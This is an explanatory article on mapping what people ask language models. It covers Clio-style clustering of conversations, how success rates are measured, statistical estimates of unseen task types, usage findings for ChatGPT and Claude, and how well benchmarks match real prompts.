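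Arena has shown a similar effect with images. In October 2026 it reported that training the image model FLUX.2-dev on 5 million Arena votes, combined with explicit scoring criteria, had raised it to second place on the site's live leaderboard. Visitors were judging new images, so memorization doesn't explain the ranking, and the model may be producing better images. But the training and ranking votes came from the same site, so the result doesn't show how much other people would like its images.

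Released prompts are therefore safest for testing models whose training ended before the prompts were released. For newer models, researchers can compare results on released prompts with those on similar prompts that have never been public. If a model does much better on the released prompts, its training data probably included them.

### The cost of staying open

A public chat service has to cover the cost of running its users' prompts, and agents have raised that cost. Arena recorded 160,480 agent tasks in a single week. If each cost $1 on average, the total would be about $160,000 a week, or more than $8 million a year. Tasks can cost far more with the strongest models. In November 2026, the median coding task with Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting cost $33.11. Arena doesn't say on its pages how much of this it pays and how much the model developers cover.

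A popular chat service may not earn enough to stay open. Yupp, founded in 2024, let people use several models for free and sold AI laboratories evaluations based on users' activity. It attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying laboratories. According to *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Yupp announced on 31 March 2026 that it was closing because it had not found strong enough demand for its product.

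## How a collection of prompts becomes a map of tasks

A log of a million conversations records only what people typed, so researchers sort the prompts into groups by the kind of work people wanted done. Each group is a task type, and together the task types form a map of tasks. To show what models can do for people, a map needs to include how often people ask for each type of task and how often models succeed at it. Most published maps include only how often people ask.

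### From conversations to named groups

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study its users' conversations without having staff read them. They also ran it on WildChat, the public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. One WildChat user wanted a caption for a short video about why local businesses should use video marketing. Clio processes a request like this in seven steps:

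1. It takes a random sample of conversations and removes duplicates.
2. A small model summarises what the user wanted in one or two sentences, leaving out names and other personal details. In this case, the user wanted a social media caption for a video about digital marketing for small businesses.
3. An embedding model turns the summary into a vector of 768 numbers.
4. A method called k-means sorts the vectors into k groups, where the analyst chooses k. The software places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle.
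5. A larger model reads 50 summaries from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a name that tells them apart. It named this group "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".
6. The model gathers similar groups into broader ones. The captions went into a group for social media content, and that went into a group for digital marketing.
7. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

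The number of conversations in each remaining group gives its frequency.

Removing duplicates takes some judgment. Fifty people asking for a video caption should count as fifty requests, but one person's script sending the same request fifty times should probably count as one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) sorted prompts that customers had sent to early OpenAI models. They dropped prompts that began with the same long passage and kept at most 200 from any user. This stops a few heavy users from dominating the map, but each task's share of the prompts no longer reflects its share of total traffic.

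The sampling method also affects the counts. Clio can sample conversations directly, or it can sample the model's replies and keep only the latest one from each conversation. If a coding conversation has 20 replies and a translation has two, the second method is about ten times as likely to pick the coding conversation as the translation.

Tamkin and colleagues had people check each stage. Reviewers read 200 conversations, half of which Anthropic's software had flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations about several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. Reviewers also checked 5,904 conversations against the groups they were in and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

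The researchers also tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations that Claude had written about 20 broad topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. This probably overstates its accuracy on real conversations, because Claude wrote each conversation to fit one topic and the researchers gave Clio the list of 20 topics for the final sorting. When Clio had to create its own broad groups, it put many questions about geopolitics into a group for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

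In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, a model rated about 10% of the raw conversations as containing private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies whether an attacker could still extract private information from Clio's output.

### How fine to make the groups

Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations vary continuously rather than forming separate clumps, so there is no true number of task types, and the analyst has to decide where to divide them. In one of their examples, Clio sorts 100,000 conversations into 1,000 narrow groups, then combines these into 100 broader groups, and then into ten. They estimate that the whole run would cost $48.81.

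A broad group may contain requests that have almost nothing in common. One WildChat user asked for concepts that are real in one philosophical sense but not in another. A second wanted to reduce the load on a graphics chip while fine-tuning a language model. At the narrowest level, Clio put the first request in a group about philosophy and the second in a group about developing language models. At the broadest level, it put both in "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A success rate for that group would average over philosophy and programming, so it would be a poor guide to performance on either.

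The most common use can also depend on how broadly the uses are grouped. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages into 24 topics and combined those into a few broad groups. The largest group was practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice. But the most common single topic was looking up specific information, which belongs to a different group.

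Coverage is the share of the relevant task types that a collection or benchmark contains, so it also depends on how finely the map divides tasks. Suppose every task in a benchmark is to repair a short Python program. On a map with ten broad groups, the benchmark covers one, programming, so its coverage is 10%. On a map with 1,000 narrow groups, it may cover only two or three, so its coverage would be below 1%.

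Narrow groups make a success rate easier to interpret but harder to estimate. If a model succeeds on 70% of attempts at a task type, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 graded attempts and about 14 points with 10. A reasonable compromise is to use the narrowest groups that still have enough attempts, and to publish success rates for the broader groups as well.

Some researchers use a fixed list of topics instead of letting software form the groups, which makes it possible to compare studies. A second paper called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, used the 24 topics from the 2025 study to compare its results with OpenAI's. However, it gave each conversation a single topic based on the first five exchanges, so a task that came up later might not count. *How Early Adopters Used Generative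 AI Worldwide* (2026), from Microsoft, assigns each mixed conversation to the field with the most evidence, so a small translation request inside a long programming session would disappear from the map.

### Frequency and success

Two task types can matter for different reasons, as this invented map shows:

| Task type | Share of prompts | Success rate | Failures per 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
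| Correcting errors in software | 6% | 60% | 240 |
| Translating a letter | 3% | 90% | 30 |
| Drafting a contract | 0.5% | 40% | 30 |

A developer who wants to prevent the most failures should start with software. Translation and contracts produce the same number of failures, but someone who needs a contract has a 60% chance of getting a bad one. Contracts would look unimportant on a map with only the first column, and like the most urgent problem on a map with only the second.

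Usage studies rarely include success because it is much harder to measure than topic. Software can usually identify the topic from the request alone. Judging success requires knowing what a good answer would be, and sometimes what happened after the conversation ended. For example, a user may find out a week later that a contract the model drafted left out a clause. Researchers can estimate success in four ways, each with its own weaknesses.

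Automatic tests are the most reliable way to check outputs such as computer programs. But people who ask a chatbot for code rarely supply a full set of tests, so someone has to write them for each prompt.

A judging model can grade any kind of conversation. For the January report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) had Claude assess its own success in two samples from November 2025. One was a million conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and the other was a million exchanges through its API, which other companies' software uses to send prompts. Claude counted 67% of the chat conversations and 49% of the API exchanges as successes. On Claude.ai, the rate was 78% for a group of requests about managing personal life and 61% for software development.

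Anthropic describes these measures as right in direction but not exact. It compared the judging model's grades with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations where users had left feedback, and found that a simple question about success worked better than a complicated one. The judge may still miss mistakes that the same model tends to make when it answers. The difference between software and personal tasks is therefore better evidence than either percentage alone. The comparison with the API is weaker because each API record contains only one prompt and one reply, so the judge couldn't see whether the model corrected a mistake in its next reply.

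Users can also report success themselves. *Working with AI* (2025) uses two samples of about 100,000 conversations each from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in the United States, all from 2024. It measures frequency with a random sample of all conversations. The second sample contains only conversations where the user clicked a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the paper uses it only to measure success because people who click may differ from people who don't.

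The resulting bias can be large. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time, and 2% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied users click. Out of 10,000 conversations, there will be 160 thumbs up and 120 thumbs down, so the success rate will look like 57%. Comparisons between task types will still be roughly right if people are equally inclined to click in all of them. That may not be true, since people know at once when a program crashes but may never find out that a medical answer was wrong.

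Users who don't click may still react in their next message, such as by thanking the model or pointing out an error. *WildReward* (2026) reports that a model trained on such reactions to score answers matched or beat conventional scoring models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found the reactions useful for understanding users but a noisy signal for training. A single complaint is therefore weak evidence that an answer was wrong, but a high rate of complaints about one type of task is a good reason to test models on it.

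The fourth way is to rerun the prompts. Researchers could take 100 prompts from each task type, send each one to a model five times and grade the outputs. Every model then gets the same tasks, so researchers can tell whether a new model is better than an old one. The drawback is the amount of grading, since a map with 1,000 task types would need 500,000 grades per model.

More accurate grading doesn't correct for people choosing what to ask. Anthropic points out that if users avoid tasks they expect to fail, the observed success rate will be higher than the rate across all the tasks they might have tried. This makes its finding about long tasks harder to interpret. On the API, success fell from about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more, while on Claude.ai it fell much more slowly. Chat users can correct the model along the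 way, which probably helps with long tasks, but they may also try only the long tasks they think will work.

### Estimating what is missing

Any sample of prompts will miss some task types. Statisticians can estimate how many, using the same methods ecologists use for species that a survey has missed. Suppose 10,000 prompts fall into 1,500 task types, of which 400 appear exactly once and 200 exactly twice.

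The first method, Good–Turing, is named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next prompt will be of a type not yet seen. If n is the number of prompts and f₁ is the number of types that appear once, then

chance of an unseen type ≈ f₁ / n = 400 / 10,000 = 4%

A prompt picked at random from the 10,000 can be treated as the next one to arrive. Its type is new if no other prompt shares it, which is true of 400 of the 10,000. About 4% of further prompts should therefore be of a type that the map lacks.

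The second method, Chao1, comes from the statistician Anne Chao and estimates the total number of types. If S is the number of types seen so far and f₂ is the number that appear twice, then

estimated total = S + f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 1,500 + 400² / (2 × 200) = 1,900

The formula gives a minimum. Suppose that a type would appear λ times on average in a sample of this size. For rare types, the chance of not appearing at all is about e^(−λ), the chance of appearing once is λe^(−λ), and the chance of appearing twice is λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding up each of these over all types gives the expected values of f₀ (the number of unseen types), f₁ and f₂. A general rule about sums, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then implies that

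f₁² ≤ 2 × f₀ × f₂

and therefore f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂). The two sides are equal only if every type is equally common. Some tasks are far more popular than others, so the true number of unseen types is probably well above 400.

The map covers at most about 79% of task types (1,500 of 1,900), but those types account for about 96% of the prompts people send. That is enough to estimate typical performance, but a risk assessor may care more about the other 4% of prompts, since a dangerous request can be very rare.

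Both methods assume that further prompts will come from the same kinds of contributors as earlier ones. If a service popular with programmers starts to attract nurses, new task types will appear faster than estimated. Both methods also treat prompts as independent, but one person who sends an unusual request three times makes that task type look more common than it is, so researchers should count each contributor only once per type.

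The estimates also depend on how researchers group the prompts. If they divide the same 10,000 prompts more finely, into 4,000 types, and 2,500 of those types appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate rises from 4% to 25%. If they use a fixed list of 24 topics, every topic will probably appear many times, and the estimate will fall to zero. Because a fixed list can't gain new topics, an estimate of zero doesn't show that the collection is complete.

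Published maps usually leave out the counts of rare requests that these methods need. Clio discards small groups to protect privacy, and in its January report Anthropic kept a group of requests only if it had at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts. In a sample of a million conversations, that minimum removes any type that makes up less than 0.05% of the total. To estimate the number of missing types, researchers would have to use an open collection such as WildChat and label the rare requests themselves.

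Neither method can count tasks that people never try because they assume a model can't do them. These tasks have no chance of appearing in the next prompt, however well the model would do them. People's assumptions can be wrong, as when LeetPrompt's participants solved problems that the setters had thought unlikely to be solved. Researchers have to look for such tasks in other ways, for example by paying people to attempt things they wouldn't normally try.

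### What people ask for

One of the first published maps covers prompts that customers typed into OpenAI's test page for developers before ChatGPT existed. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort them into ten categories. Generating text accounted for 45.6% of the prompts, answering open questions for 12.4%, brainstorming for 11.2%, chat for 8.4% and rewriting for 6.6%. Summarising, classifying, extracting information and answering questions about a supplied text together made up only 12.2%. These customers were early users who sought out an experimental model, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

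The 2025 study of ChatGPT covers a much wider group of people. OpenAI says it drew on 1.5 million conversations, at a time when the service had 700 million weekly users. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of use, while programming had a fairly small share. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages. Writing fell from 36% to 24% during the study, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Writing was still the main use at work, at 40% of work-related messages.

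In November 2025, Anthropic classified 34% of Claude.ai conversations and 46% of API traffic as computer and mathematical work. The most common task, correcting errors in software, made up 6% of Claude.ai conversations. The data contained more than 3,000 work tasks, and the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations.

The service that collects the prompts strongly affects the map. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on older public collections, coding made up 15 to 25% of the conversations. WildChat also had many requests to write prompts for an image generator, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had many attempts to test a model's limits. Both kinds of prompt are probably more common in those collections than among ordinary users.

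In its June report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what the model produced instead of by occupation. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth of conversations. That is about half of programming's share in November, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The June figures use different categories, and they cover the chat service and an assistant for office work, but not Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

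The June report also shows how much the date of a sample matters. Earlier reports each covered a single week, but Anthropic now samples continuously. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April 2026, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A map made from that week alone would overstate how often people ask about tax.

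Frequent tasks aren't necessarily the ones people value most. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a November study of 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the sessions. But the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

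### Common tasks without a good test

Researchers can compare a map with existing benchmarks to find tasks that people often bring to a model but the benchmarks don't test properly. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that public datasets mostly contained tasks that software could grade easily, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%.

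The gap affected the models as well as the tests. The researchers trained versions of GPT-3 on two large collections of public tasks, FLAN and T0, and compared them with InstructGPT, which they had trained with customers' prompts and human feedback. On customers' prompts, human judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN version's 78% of the time and to the T0 version's 79% of the time. InstructGPT was also trained on human rankings, so the choice of tasks doesn't explain the whole difference.

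Some of the gap remained three years later. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, compared existing benchmarks with six capabilities that people commonly use and found suitable benchmarks for four. They also found that existing benchmarks are poor at measuring efficiency, which matters to people who want to save time.

Other researchers have built benchmarks directly from users' prompts. According to *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), WildBench has 1,024 prompts, some with several turns. Each prompt has its own human-checked list of grading criteria. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports that the second version of Arena-Hard has 750 prompts and uses a judging model to compare each answer with one from a baseline model.

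*RSI Arena* (2026) compares benchmark scores with ratings from people for ten models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two agree perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated:

| Benchmark | Content | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Users' prompts | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Users' prompts | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.77 |
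| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

With only ten models, these numbers are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Arena-Hard runs from about 0.47 to 0.96, so WildBench's lead over it may be due to chance. But the difference between WildBench and the mathematics competitions is unlikely to be due to chance.

A high correlation with human ratings doesn't prove that a benchmark measures success. In the same study, models with longer answers tended to get higher ratings from people, with a correlation of 0.78. If judging models also rate long answers higher, they will agree with people partly for that reason. Mathematics competitions can still be good tests despite their result. They measure whether a model can solve hard problems, which few people ask a chatbot to do and few could check.

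Benchmarks made from real prompts may also contain a different mix of tasks from the tasks people bring to language models. Their creators often want hard prompts that separate the best models. Of Arena-Hard's 750 prompts, 500 involve software engineering or mathematics and 250 involve creative writing. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports that WildBench's prompts average 499 tokens, more than five times the average in MT-Bench, an older benchmark.

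Researchers can correct for this by weighting each task type by how often people ask for it, just as they can weight languages. A model that succeeds on 80% of technical prompts and 60% of others scores 73% on a benchmark where two thirds of the prompts are technical. On a chat service where only one sixth are technical, its expected success rate is 63%. The correction works only for task types in the benchmark. To cover a common task that has no test, someone must first collect examples and decide what counts as a good answer.
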